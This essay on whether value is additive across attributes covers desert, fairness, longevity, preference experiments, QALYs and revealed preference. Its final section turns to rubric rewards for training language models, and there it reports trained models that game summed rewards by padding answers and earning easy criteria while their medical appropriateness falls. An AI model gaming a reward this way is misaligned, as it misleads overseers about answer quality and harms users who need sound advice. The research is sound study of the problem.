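Brown thinks the rule is arbitrary. If there are exactly five outcomes, for instance, no basis exists, because two or more freely combining attributes can't produce a prime number of combinations. The rule is also easy to get around. Suppose lunch matters too and has nothing to do with virtue or happiness. We can treat the four combinations of virtue and happiness as four levels of one attribute, with lunch as the other. These two attributes form a basis, and the view that the rule excluded is additive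 on it.

### Parts that can exist alone

In Brown's diagnosis, the careless version of additivity counts some things twice. One fact is part of another, in his sense, if the second can't hold without the first. Being virtuous and being happy share a part, namely being virtuous or happy, so adding their values counts this part twice. We should add the values only of facts that don't overlap:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

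The smallest parts are facts that exclude a single outcome, such as her not being both vicious and happy. These never overlap, and an outcome occurs exactly when all the others are excluded. Its value must therefore be the sum of the values of excluding the others. If there are n outcomes whose values vᵢ add up to S, we can make this work by setting the value of excluding outcome i at

S/(n − 1) − vᵢ.

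In the Kantian example, S is 12 and n is 4, so excluding the outcomes worth 6, 4, 2 and 0 is worth −2, 0, 2 and 4 respectively. The best outcome excludes the other three, so its value is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The same formula works for any values, including the values 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the view that Oddie's rule disallowed. So even careful additivity does not constrain the values of complete outcomes.

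It does give strange values to less specific facts. Being vicious excludes the outcomes worth 6 and 4, so its value is −2 + 0 = −2, but the only two ways of being vicious are worth 2 and 0. In *On Brown on the composition of value*, Schwarz argues that the value of such a fact should lie between the values of the different ways it could be true. He recommends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's approach, which averages those values, weighted by probability. Suppose winning the lottery is worth 10, getting killed is worth −100, and if one of them happens, there is a 99% chance that it is getting killed. Then the fact that one of them happens is worth −98.9.

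Brown can accept that these values are strange, because he thinks they have no practical importance. Just as nothing can be merely red without being scarlet, crimson or some other shade, nobody can be merely virtuous without being happy or unhappy. He calls such things incomplete. Suppose we can give someone a benefit that would make her happy, but we don't know whether she is virtuous. In the Kantian table, making a virtuous person unhappy and making a vicious person happy are equally bad mistakes, since each lowers the value by 2. So we should give her the benefit if she is more likely to be virtuous than vicious. We can work this out from the values of the complete outcomes, without deciding what happiness is worth by itself.

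Physical parts are different, because they can exist on their own. Brown imagines a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. Someone could cut it in two and hang the halves separately, which would remove the contrast. Suppose each half is worth 1 alone and the painting is worth 5. We can't restore additivity by valuing each half at 2½, because a half hung alone would still be worth only 1. Brown concludes that additivity is a significant claim only where at least some parts can exist independently, and that it is also quite implausible for material objects.

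He seems right that additivity is empty for outcomes if we can choose the attributes after seeing the ranking. But once we have settled on a list, additivity rules out some rankings. For example, someone who scores outcomes by virtue and happiness can't represent the Kantian view with any subvalues. So it matters whether there are reasons to choose one list over another. Brown doubts that there are, since different lists can agree about every complete outcome. Schwarz says he isn't sure how to respond, but he denies that judgements about complete outcomes are all we have to go on. We also think about the pros and cons of an outcome, usually before we reach a verdict on the whole.

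### Explaining and relabelling

The job seeker's hours of travel are a good example of a new attribute that explains something. Commuting an hour each way three days a week and commuting 36 minutes each way five days a week both take six hours a week, so the job seeker should find them equally good, other things being equal. If the job seeker prefers one to the other, hours of travel is the wrong attribute. We get no such test if we just give each combination of commute and office days its own number.

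Schwarz's example of concentration also passes this test. If he dislikes music on his bicycle because it breaks his concentration, he should dislike phone calls there too, and he may not mind music while he washes up. But Schwarz would also let someone who wants to be rich or famous, but not both, list "not being both" as a third thing they care about. That repeats the preference without explaining it. Saying that rich celebrities have no privacy would begin to explain it, and we could then ask whether the person also avoids other ways of losing their privacy.

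Desert is somewhere in between. It applies to much more than happiness, and people had the idea long before anyone needed it to preserve additivity. But if desert contributes the same amount for everyone, then making a vicious person unhappy is worth giving up as much for as making a virtuous person happy. I doubt that many people believe this. Someone can think that virtuous people deserve to be happy and still see very little good in the misery of vicious people. Representing that view requires separate attributes for deserved happiness and deserved unhappiness. Together with virtue, that makes three subvalues for four outcomes. Since we can set the value of the worst outcome to zero, three subvalues are enough to fit any values for the other three.

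*Atomism About Value* (Alm 2004) offers another way to choose between lists. It defends the view that simple features, each of which always makes the same contribution, ultimately determine the moral value of everything. A feature is fundamental in a given context if no other fact about value determines what it contributes there. On the Kantian view, happiness does not seem to be fundamental, because its contribution depends on whether the person deserves it. This gives us a reason to list desert instead of happiness without appealing to sums. But it assumes that desert explains the value of happiness. Moore could reply that the combination of virtue and happiness is valuable in itself, and we can't tell from the ranking which view is right.

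### Gaps between the deserving and the undeserving

We could avoid choosing between happiness and desert by giving each person a single attribute that records both how happy they are and whether they deserve it. But a reader called Robbie, commenting on Schwarz's post in 2023, pointed out that this can conflict with restricted solvability, which the theorem requires. Restricted solvability says that if some levels of an attribute are too good to match a given option and others are too bad, some level matches it exactly. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than the happiness of undeserving people, the attribute's values may form two separate "islands", with no level in the gap between them to provide a match.

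Suppose, for example, that a deserving person contributes between 10 and 11, depending on how happy they are, and an undeserving person contributes between 0 and 1. If Bob and Cat both contribute 0, the total is between 0 and 1 when Ann is undeserving and between 10 and 11 when she is deserving. An outcome in which all three are undeserving and contribute 1 each has a total of 3. While Bob and Cat contribute 0, some levels of Ann's attribute give a total below 3 and others give a total above 3, but none gives exactly 3.

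We started this example with a sum, so it shows only that the theorem can fail to apply, and value might still be additive. But it might not. Suppose there are five attributes with two islands each, and that which islands an outcome is on always matters more than its position within them. We could rank the 32 combinations of islands in the same order as the tenant's 32 combinations of amenities, which satisfied independence but had no additive value function. Within each combination, we could rank outcomes by adding up their positions. This ranking is strongly separable, and no additive value function fits it. (If the attributes belonged to five people, impartiality would rule it out, because it would treat some people's desert as more important than others'.)

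As a possible repair, Robbie suggested filling the gaps with imaginary levels, finding an additive value function for the larger set of outcomes, and then discarding the extra levels. Schwarz replied that solvability looks like a typical assumption about the richness of the set of outcomes, so perhaps it isn't a serious constraint. He added that it was worth more thought, though he hadn't seen any opponent of additivity mention it.

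The repair works only if we can extend the ranking to the imaginary outcomes without breaking any of the theorem's other conditions. We can't do this with the five attributes. If we could, the larger set would have an additive value function that also fit the original outcomes, and no additive function fits those. Whether we can fill the gaps depends on the ranking, so a defender of additivity can't assume that we can.

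### Fairness as an individual good

Broome uses redescription in ethics and calls it "dispersion". Dispersion takes a value that seems to lie in a relation between people, or between times, and treats it as part of the good of each person or time. Broome points out that this is always formally possible. If biodiversity is valuable, we could divide its value into shares, give everyone a share, and say that each share is part of that person's wellbeing. But Broome requires an independent reason to think that biodiversity is good for those people. Without one, we would have to know the total value before we could divide it, so the shares could not help us find the total.

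Broome thinks that equality passes this test. Inequality seems to be a fact about a whole group, but he argues that it is bad because it is unfair, and that unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it. We can see what this achieves with his options G and H, the gambles that leave Ann and Bob equal under G and unequal under H. Suppose they have equal claims, and that it is worse by ½ for a person to get less than someone with an equal claim. Under H, the lower level then falls from 1 to ½:

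| | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option G | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| Option H | (2, ½) | (½, 2) | 1.25 |

If each person's good is their expected level, G is better for both Ann and Bob, so someone who prefers G no longer has to reject any of Harsanyi's premises.

The drawback of this finer description is that we can't work out Bob's wellbeing without looking at Ann's. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, Broome's basic principle of fairness is that we should treat equal claims equally, so whether one person has been treated fairly depends on how others have been treated. Some combinations also become impossible. For example, Bob can't be at ½ because he got less than Ann while Ann is at ½ because she got less than Bob. Including fairness, like including desert, moves the dependence into the facts about which outcomes are possible.

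Even so, the redescription has substantive implications. If Ann drops from 2 to 1 and Bob stays at 1, the theory implies that Bob is better off, because he no longer suffers any unfairness. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the redescription, whatever they think of G and H. The theory also seems to imply that some inequalities are harmless. For example, if everyone is young and later old, inequality between young and old does not seem to treat anyone unfairly.

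### Dating the value of a long life

Longevity is harder to disperse. Broome objected to scoring history year by year because each year can look the same whether people live long lives or short ones. We could answer this objection by counting longevity as part of a person's health, and so as part of their wellbeing in every year they are alive.

Broome shows that this doesn't work. In one history, two people are alive at any moment and everyone lives for two years. In another, two people are also alive at any moment, but one has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. Over six years, the first history contains six lives and the second contains eight, so anyone who values longevity should prefer the first. But if we add the length of each living person's life to the score for the year, every year gets an extra 2 + 2 = 4 in the first history and 3 + 1 = 4 in the second. A life of L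 years gets L added L times, so people who live longer also have their longevity counted more often. Counting only the years a person has left also produces a tie over the six years.

Subtracting 1/L in each year of a life that lasts L years would break the tie. In each year, we would subtract ½ + ½ = 1 in the first history and ⅓ + 1 = 1⅓ in the second. This works because the subtractions add up to 1 over any life, so in effect we subtract a fixed amount per person. But the only reason to choose 1/L is that it produces the right total, and Broome considers this kind of dispersion pointless.

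In a 2020 seminar, Broome explains a proposal by the philosopher Iwao Hirose that has a better rationale. A person who dies early loses the rest of their life, so we should subtract that loss in the year they die. Suppose one person is born each year, and people could live for four years at level w but die after two. In any year, one person is in their first year and one is in their last, so the year scores w + (w − 2w) = 0. If people instead live for all four years and two are alive at any time, each year scores 2w. The history with longer lives scores higher, as it should.

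Broome objects that this counts the same loss twice. An early death already lowers the total, because the years the person would have lived add nothing to it. He illustrates the problem with two histories in which one person is born each year. In the first, people die after two good years. In the second, they live for two more years at −¼w, a level so low that it would be better to die. The scores for each year are:

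| | Wellbeing alone | Minus lost years | Minus c at each death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death after two good years | 2w | 2w − 2w = 0 | 2w − c |
| Two more years at −¼w | 1½w | 1½w | 1½w − c |

Hirose's method prefers the second history, although it is worse for everyone in it.

Hirose could reply that the lost years would have been bad, so we should subtract −½w, not 2w. The first history then scores 2½w a year, and the ranking is correct. But the double counting remains, because two miserable years worth −½w now make a difference of w. If the lost years would have been good, each at level w, living them would count as a gain of 4w. We could then justify sacrificing 3w of someone else's wellbeing to give a person two years worth only 2w.

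The last column of the table shows Broome's alternative, which subtracts the critical level c (he also calls it the neutral level) in the year that each person dies. Everyone dies once, so the subtraction is the same for a long life as for a short one and can't reverse the ranking of the two histories. The method still favours longevity, because longer lives mean fewer deaths. With two people alive at any time, the yearly score is 2w − c if people live for two years, and alternates between 2w − c and 2w if they live for four.

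Broome would rather subtract c when a person comes into existence. He thinks this happens gradually, so he spreads the subtraction over the early part of a life. Suppose a full life has four periods at level 1, c is 3, and becoming a person takes the first two periods. A full life contributes 4 − 3 = 1. A life that ends after two periods, in young adulthood, contributes 2 − 3 = −1. A life that ends after one period, in infancy, contributes 1 − 1½ = −½. Compared with a full life, the young adult's death lowers the total by 2 and the infant's by 1½, which agrees with the common view that it is worse for a young adult to die than for an infant.

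This may be a good reason to subtract less for an infant, but it isn't a reason to subtract at any particular time. We could wait until the infant dies, subtract 1½ then, and get the same totals. In *The value of living longer*, Broome had doubted that anyone could justify dispersing longevity, because longevity seemed to him a feature of a life as a whole. The later proposal makes the scores for each year add up correctly, but it doesn't really remove that doubt.

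The date of the subtraction matters if we discount the years, though not if we only add them up, and discounting is the main reason economists want a value for each year. At 2% a year, a subtraction at the end of an 80-year life counts only a fifth as much as the same subtraction at birth. Two economists could therefore agree about c and about every year of a person's life, but disagree about whether it would be better for that person to exist, if they subtract c at different dates.

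## Do people's actual preferences satisfy the conditions?

People often violate preferential independence when they choose between sequences of events, but in one large set of tests they satisfied it when comparing health over many years. A violation may mean that people care about how the attributes combine, that the experimenter listed the wrong attributes, or that people made a mistake.

### Spreading out the treats

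Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 51 visitors to a Chicago science museum to plan their dinners for five Saturdays. Each visitor chose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Chosen by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | French | home | home | home | home | 12% |
| B | home | home | French | home | home | 88% |
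| C | French | home | home | home | lobster | 51% |
| D | home | home | French | home | lobster | 49% |

The two choices differ only in the fifth Saturday, which is the same for both options in each pair. So if the first and third Saturdays together were preferentially independent of the rest, anyone who preferred B would also prefer D. But 45 of the 51 people chose B and 26 chose C, so at least 20 chose both B and C. No additive value function can explain that combination, unless those people were indifferent both times. Random mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because people would have to make far more of them in one choice than in the other.

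The visitors seem to have wanted their treats spread out. B puts the only treat in the middle of the five weeks, and C puts one at each end, whereas D leaves the first two Saturdays without one. The choices can't be explained more simply by people caring about changes from one Saturday to the next. Because of the dinners at home in between, moving the French dinner from the first Saturday to the third affects those changes in the same way in both pairs.

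This is a failure of strong separability only. A fancy dinner may still be an improvement on any Saturday, whatever happens on the others.

### Improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec built a formula with one term for improvement over time and another for even spread. At the end of each period, we work out how much less value the person has had so far than if the total had been spread evenly. Let D be the sum of these shortfalls, counting any excess as negative, and let A be the sum of their sizes, ignoring the signs. The value of a sequence is then

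total + βD + σA.

Someone who likes improvement has a positive β, and someone who likes even spread has a negative σ. Here is a version of the dinner problem with three weekends, in which dinner at home is worth 0, French 1 and lobster 2:

| Dinners | Shortfalls after weekends 1 and 2 | D | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, home, home | −⅔, −⅓ | −1 | 1 |
| home, French, home | ⅓, −⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
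| French, home, lobster | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| home, French, lobster | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

Without the lobster, postponing the French dinner improves the trend and the spread. With the lobster, it improves the trend but makes the spread worse. So the person's preference reverses if spread matters more to them than improvement, that is, if −σ is greater than β.

Only A makes the value non-additive, so the two motives have different implications for independence. With three weekends, D is the value of the third minus the value of the first, so a preference for improvement only changes the weights in a sum, as in Temkin's example of improving and declining lives.

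The formula does not fully explain the dinners, though. In a separate study, 52 museum visitors rated sequences of weekends, and the average estimates were 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ. Someone with those values would not reverse their preference, so the formula can account for the reversal only if a good number of people care about spread much more than the average visitor did.

In a more direct test of independence, another 57 visitors rated sequences of five weekends, each boring, moderately enjoyable or very enjoyable. The researchers compared sequences that were identical except that one weekend was boring in one and very enjoyable in the other. By Wakker's version of strong separability, changing that weekend should not affect how people rank combinations of the other four. Changing the second, third, fourth or fifth weekend did affect the ranking, but the evidence for the first was too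 weak to reject independence.

The dinner choices alone would not show a real failure of separability. Broome thinks consumption obviously isn't separable, and a French dinner may be less exciting with a lobster dinner two weeks away. If so, the attributes should be how much people enjoy each Saturday. But the later study described the weekends by how enjoyable they were, and independence still failed. Anticipation doesn't explain this either, at least in the simple form that Loewenstein and Prelec consider. In that form, each event gains value in proportion to the time spent looking forward to it, which again only changes the weights. I think the most natural reading is that many people care about the pattern itself, and wanting to spread out good weekends doesn't look like a mistake.

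### When the question changes the answer

Other preferences reported in the same paper look more like mistakes. Of 82 Harvard students who preferred a French dinner to a Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When the question also mentioned a dinner at home on the other date, most preferred the French dinner in two months. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so the options in the two questions are practically the same, and no ordering, separable or not, can rank them both ways.

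The researchers also asked 101 museum visitors to imagine having two coupons for fancy dinners. Visitors with no deadline planned to use the second coupon after a median of 8 weeks, compared with 26 weeks for those with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes options, so it gives nobody a reason to wait longer. The two-year deadline may instead have suggested a period over which to spread the dinners. If so, the relevant list of times depends on how the question is asked, and a test of independence may give different results with a different list.

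Some odd patterns don't violate the conditions. In another question, 48 visitors had to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and another with friends. If the weekends were consecutive, 90% wanted to see the aunt first, but only 52% did if the weekends were 26 weeks apart. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that ordinary weights on times can't explain this, because the weights would have to rise from each weekend to the next but fall over the 26 weeks. But they asked about only two pairs of consecutive weekends, one starting immediately and one starting 26 weeks later. The weights could rise within each pair and fall between one pair and the next.

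### Rating whole lives

The same issue arises when people judge whole lives. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reported three studies in which people judged how desirable various lives were. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued with some mildly pleasant years. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life higher if it continued with some moderately bad years. The researchers named this effect after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn.

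Each result alone is consistent with an additive account. But suppose that "dead" is one possible level of the later years. If the ratings are additive, the first result implies that mildly pleasant years have a lower subvalue than being dead, and the second implies that moderately bad years have a higher subvalue than being dead. Moderately bad years would then be better than mildly pleasant ones. Nobody is likely to accept that, so the two results together are strong evidence against any additive account of these ratings.

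Both results would follow if people judged a life by its average level. Thirty years at level 10 average 10, and adding five years at level 5 lowers the average to about 9.3, although it raises the total from 300 to 325. Adding five years at −5 to thirty years at −10 raises the average from −10 to about −9.3, although it makes the total worse. But people also gave the end of a life special weight. Adding the years in the middle had a weaker effect than adding them at the end, even though the average would be the same in either case.

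People who rate lives this way may have misunderstood what they were rating. When asked how desirable a life is, they might report how good it was while it lasted, just as someone can call a short film better than a long one without wishing the long one had ended sooner. The researchers found that people neglected duration throughout. The additive view would face a more serious problem if people who had thought about the extra years still preferred to die before them.

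*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) gives further reason to be careful with such ratings. In the study, 68 students rated short life stories from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies. In another version, people find out after his death that the drug causes birth defects. In another story, Jose, a political activist, dies in prison, and in one version his country later honours him as a hero.

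| | Life only | With events after death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex: goodness of life | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex: total happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose: goodness of life | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose: total happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The changes in the goodness ratings could reflect a considered view. Someone may think a life goes better if its work succeeds, even after death, and a list of yearly wellbeing would then leave out an attribute that matters. But what people discover after Alex's death can't change how happy he was. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students' overall impression of the story influenced their happiness ratings, or that some didn't take "happiness" to mean happiness experienced during the life. If an overall impression can move happiness ratings by 13 points, it may also account for part of the 28-point fall in goodness ratings.

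Velleman compared lives to stories, so the students might have just been rating the stories. Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other students how engaging each story was. They found Jose's story with the posthumous honours the most engaging, and the least engaging was about a man who worked, raised two children and went fly-fishing. Yet students considered that man's life one of the best. Across all the stories, the correlation between ratings of how engaging the story was and ratings of how good the life was came to only 0.06.

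A preference for lives that improve may also have more to do with the choice of attributes than with their order. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* agrees with Dorsey that the features that often accompany the slope matter, rather than the slope itself. If an experimenter describes a life only by its yearly levels, people may assume other features, such as effort that pays off. Their answers would then violate independence for the yearly levels even if they don't care about the order.

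### Health over thirty years

Health economists have a practical reason to test these conditions, since they calculate QALYs by adding up the value of health in each year. In *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, Treadwell (1998) tested preferential independence directly by changing the health state that two profiles shared in some year. In the first of two experiments, 98 people compared 30-year profiles, and independence held reliably in all 27 tests.

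Health may have passed the test and weekends failed because people want to spread out treats but have no similar wish for years of good health. The two kinds of test may also differ in sensitivity. A change in a shared attribute reverses a preference only if the options were close enough to begin with, as they were for the visitor choosing between the gallery and lunch. If one health profile is much better than the other, people will prefer it even if the years interact. So the 27 passes are good evidence that any interactions were too small to reverse the preferences in those comparisons, but weaker evidence that there were none.

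When treatments have uncertain results, expected QALYs are a good guide to choices only if people's preferences meet additive independence, a stronger condition than preferential independence. *Testing the Additive Independence Assumption in the QALY Model* (Spencer, 2000) tests that condition with stylised profiles in which health improves or deteriorates, because earlier research suggested that people care about the order of health states.

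Someone could pass Treadwell's test and fail a test of additive independence. For example, a patient offered Broome's two gambles over good and bad years may prefer the one that guarantees a good year, even if their ranking of profiles without risk is perfectly additive. This preference looks like ordinary caution and gives no reason to suspect an error. Nor does it show that the patient's years of health interact in choices without risk.

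Economists also assume that the value of a state of health does not depend on how long it lasts. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview of the method, lists this as an assumption of utility independence between health and length of life, and notes that many of the standard assumptions remain in dispute. The assumption fails if people can bear a painful condition for a month but not for ten years. It could fail even if preferential independence held across the years, because its attributes are the state of health and its duration rather than the individual years.

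### What purchases can reveal

Shopping records can refute separability without any assumption about the formula behind a person's choices. The basic idea is that a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other was cheaper, she must strictly prefer the first, provided that she always wants more of something. The following example uses numbers from Quah (2014), in *A test for weakly separable preferences*, with names added for the goods:

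| | Week 1 price | Week 1 purchase | Week 2 price | Week 2 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea | £1.00 | 1 | £1.50 | 2 |
| Coffee | £1.50 | 2 | £1.00 | 1 |
| Lemons | £2.00 | 0 | £1.00 | 1 |
| Cream | £1.00 | 1 | £2.00 | 0 |

The shopper spent £5 each week. In either week, the other week's basket would have cost £5.50, so her two choices of basket don't conflict. But her choices of drinks would conflict if tea and coffee formed a separable block. In week 1, she spent £4 on one packet of tea and two of coffee, when two of tea and one of coffee would have cost £3.50. With a separable block, she would have to prefer the first combination, since otherwise she could have bought the second and had 50p left for more. In week 2 the prices were reversed, and the same reasoning implies that she prefers the second combination, which is a contradiction. So tea and coffee are not separable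 from lemons and cream, whatever her value function looks like, probably because she takes cream in her coffee and lemon in her tea.

The same purchases are compatible with separability in the other direction. By Quah's theorem, they fit a value function in which the ranking of combinations of lemons and cream doesn't depend on the drinks.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that a set of purchases fits some value function if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Quah shows that to test weak separability, we must check for such cycles among whole baskets and within each block, and also find a ranking of the combinations within each block such that no new cycle appears when we use these rankings to compare whole baskets. A finite set of purchases leaves only finitely many rankings to try. Earlier tests by Hal Varian and others also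 required the value function to be concave. Quah gives an example of purchases that fit a weakly separable function but no concave one, so purchases that fail the older tests may still fit a weakly separable function.

Sums leave stronger traces in the data. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a test for value functions of the form u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ), with the same concave function u for every good. It makes little sense for tea and lemons, but the "goods" can also be amounts of money to spend in different years. If u is smooth and the person buys some of each good, the best affordable plan satisfies

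u′(x₁)/u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. Because u is concave, a larger amount can't have a higher marginal value, so the person never buys more of a dearer good than of a cheaper one. Someone who spends more in the dearer year therefore refutes this particular sum. But they may just care more about that year, in which case a sum with different weights could still fit.

Purchases are also an imperfect record of the attributes that matter. A shopper who buys two packets of coffee may drink one of them next month, and her tastes may change between the two weeks. Either could produce a contradiction even if her preferences at any one time were separable. A lack of contradictions can also be misleading, because when relative prices hardly change, few purchases conflict and almost any shopper will pass.

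### Why sums can still predict well

A sum can predict most choices correctly even when independence is false. The tenant in the first section had a ranking of eight flats that was weakly but not strongly separable. If a flat gets 4 points for the lower rent, 2 for the beach and 1 for the larger size, the totals correctly predict the tenant's preference in 27 of the 28 pairs. They are wrong only about the two middle flats at £500, where the tenant prefers the larger flat in the centre to the smaller one at the beach. A general test of predictions would score the sum at 96%, while a test of independence would focus on the pair it gets wrong.

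The study of 52 museum visitors shows the same thing with real data. They rated all 30 possible orders of two boring weekends, two moderately enjoyable ones and one very enjoyable one, on a scale from 1 to 10. Loewenstein and Prelec fitted a standard discounting formula to each person's ratings, and the average correlation between its predictions and the ratings was 0.38. Their non-additive formula reached 0.52 when they fixed the value of a moderate weekend halfway between the others, and 0.60 when they let that value vary.

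But exponential discounting is a very restricted kind of sum. If we give each kind of weekend its own subvalue in each position and fit these to the published average ratings, the correlation is about 0.82. The non-additive formula reaches about 0.84 on the same averages. (The correlations are higher than before partly because averaging removes individual differences. The sum also has eight free numbers to adjust, compared with two in the other formula.)

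Yet the averages clearly violate independence. Suppose that of the first and fourth weekends, one is moderate and the other boring. Which order is better depends on the remaining three weekends:

| Second, third and fifth weekends | Moderate weekend first | Moderate weekend fourth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| boring, moderate, very enjoyable | 7.32 | 6.11 |
| moderate, very enjoyable, boring | 3.55 | 5.58 |

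In the best-fitting sum, moving the moderate weekend from first to fourth always adds about 0.8 to the rating. But the actual rating falls by 1.21 in the first row and rises by 2.03 in the second. The sum replaces many different effects with a kind of average, which works well overall because people usually prefer treats to come later.

Sums also fit people's preferences better when the options are similar. Even in Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, a small improvement in one weekend affects the total as if value were additive, because it rarely changes whether the person is ahead of or behind an even spread. This is probably why Keeney and Nair could accept independence as an approximation within the ranges the engineering firm was considering.

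The sum can predict well on average and still fail to identify the best option. The visitors' favourite sequence was moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable, but it ranks only seventh by the sum. The sequence with the highest sum starts with two boring weekends in a row, and the visitors ranked it fifth.

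## Can the outcomes of an AI system's actions be scored one attribute at a time?

Developers already score AI systems this way. To train a language model on tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice, they often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A second model, called the judge, checks each answer against each criterion. A formula turns the results into one number, the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the formula

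r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ)/(w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

This is an additive value function with the criteria as attributes, so it assumes strong separability. With these weights, meeting two important criteria is better than meeting one essential criterion, whatever else the answer contains. Training also assumes additive independence, because it raises the expected reward and so treats the sum as a utility function.

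### Criteria that depend on one another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that real rubrics often violate these assumptions. For example, an answer should earn less credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly to answers that give medical advice.

Their method links each criterion to its prerequisites and discounts its score when a prerequisite probably fails. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to accuracy and use of evidence, and the judge scores an answer 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for evidence. A plain average gives 0.5. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the method keeps only a fifth of the evidence score if the facts are wrong. With the accuracy score used as the probability that the facts are right, the evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25,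 and the average falls to about 0.18.

They trained two small language models with different rules and averaged the results on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule for combining scores | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, with prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Discount for failed prerequisites | 72.6 | 73.9 |
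| No credit without prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |

The second row keeps the sum but redescribes the attributes, much as hours of travel replaced commute and office days for the job seeker. This recovered about half of the improvement. The strictest rule did worse than the sum, probably because a judge's mistake about one criterion can cancel deserved credit for others. Because the benchmarks also grade answers by rubrics, a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers is useful extra evidence. Excluding ties, annotators preferred the answer from the model trained with the discount 73% of the time.

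### What training does with a sum

Treating criteria as independent can do more harm in training than in grading, because the model learns which points are easiest to earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a reward for a tool-using model with separate terms for correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and whether actions were valid. The model could earn points for grounding even when its answer was wrong, so it could give up correctness for easier points.

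*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this in medicine by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards. "Coverage" is the model's score on detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training aims to raise. "Appropriateness" is its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

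| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

After training with the sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question.

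Grouping the criteria changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose the model meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, all independently. With an equally weighted sum, raising any one of these chances by ten percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the answer is rewarded only when it meets all three, the same increase adds 0.081 for the hard criterion and 0.018 for an easy one.

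The grouped reward used the same criteria, word for word, so the comparison is good evidence that summing them caused part of the harm. The overall score is harder to interpret, because a judge who reads the whole answer may notice faults that no criterion mentions. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single score gave their best results overall.

But no reward in the table restored appropriateness to its starting level. The grouped reward still adds up across groups, so padding an answer can still increase it. The results varied by subject. Training with a sum lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. Grouping the original criteria helped very little in science. Language models did all the scoring, and the trained models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

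### Alternatives that are still sums

Some proposed replacements for a weighted sum are still additive. *FACES* (2026) compares ways of combining five scores for emotional support conversations. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter of responses by average score, but there were none in the top quarter by geometric mean. However, the geometric mean of positive scores ranks responses in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. The result therefore supports giving very low scores more influence, which an additive value function can do. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes this approach by transforming each score before adding.

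Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, also transform the scores first. They point out that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Suppose the judge's score rises by 10 when an answer meets either of two criteria, but by 30 when it meets a third. An answer that meets only the third then outscores one that meets the other two. In one test, rescaling the criteria to equalise these rises lowered the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified noise. Limiting extreme scores worked better. But these tests can't show whether value is additive, because they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets.

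A score with a gate is not a simple sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, object that a weighted sum makes all gains "mutually compensatory", so they set the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. Among answers that fail one, the gate turns preferences over the optional criteria into indifference but doesn't reverse them, so the ranking is separable only in the non-strict sense that George studied. Their method beat training on a single check of the final answer, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. In *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, breaking a strict rule brings a penalty score for one dimension of behaviour, but the scores for the dimensions are still added together.

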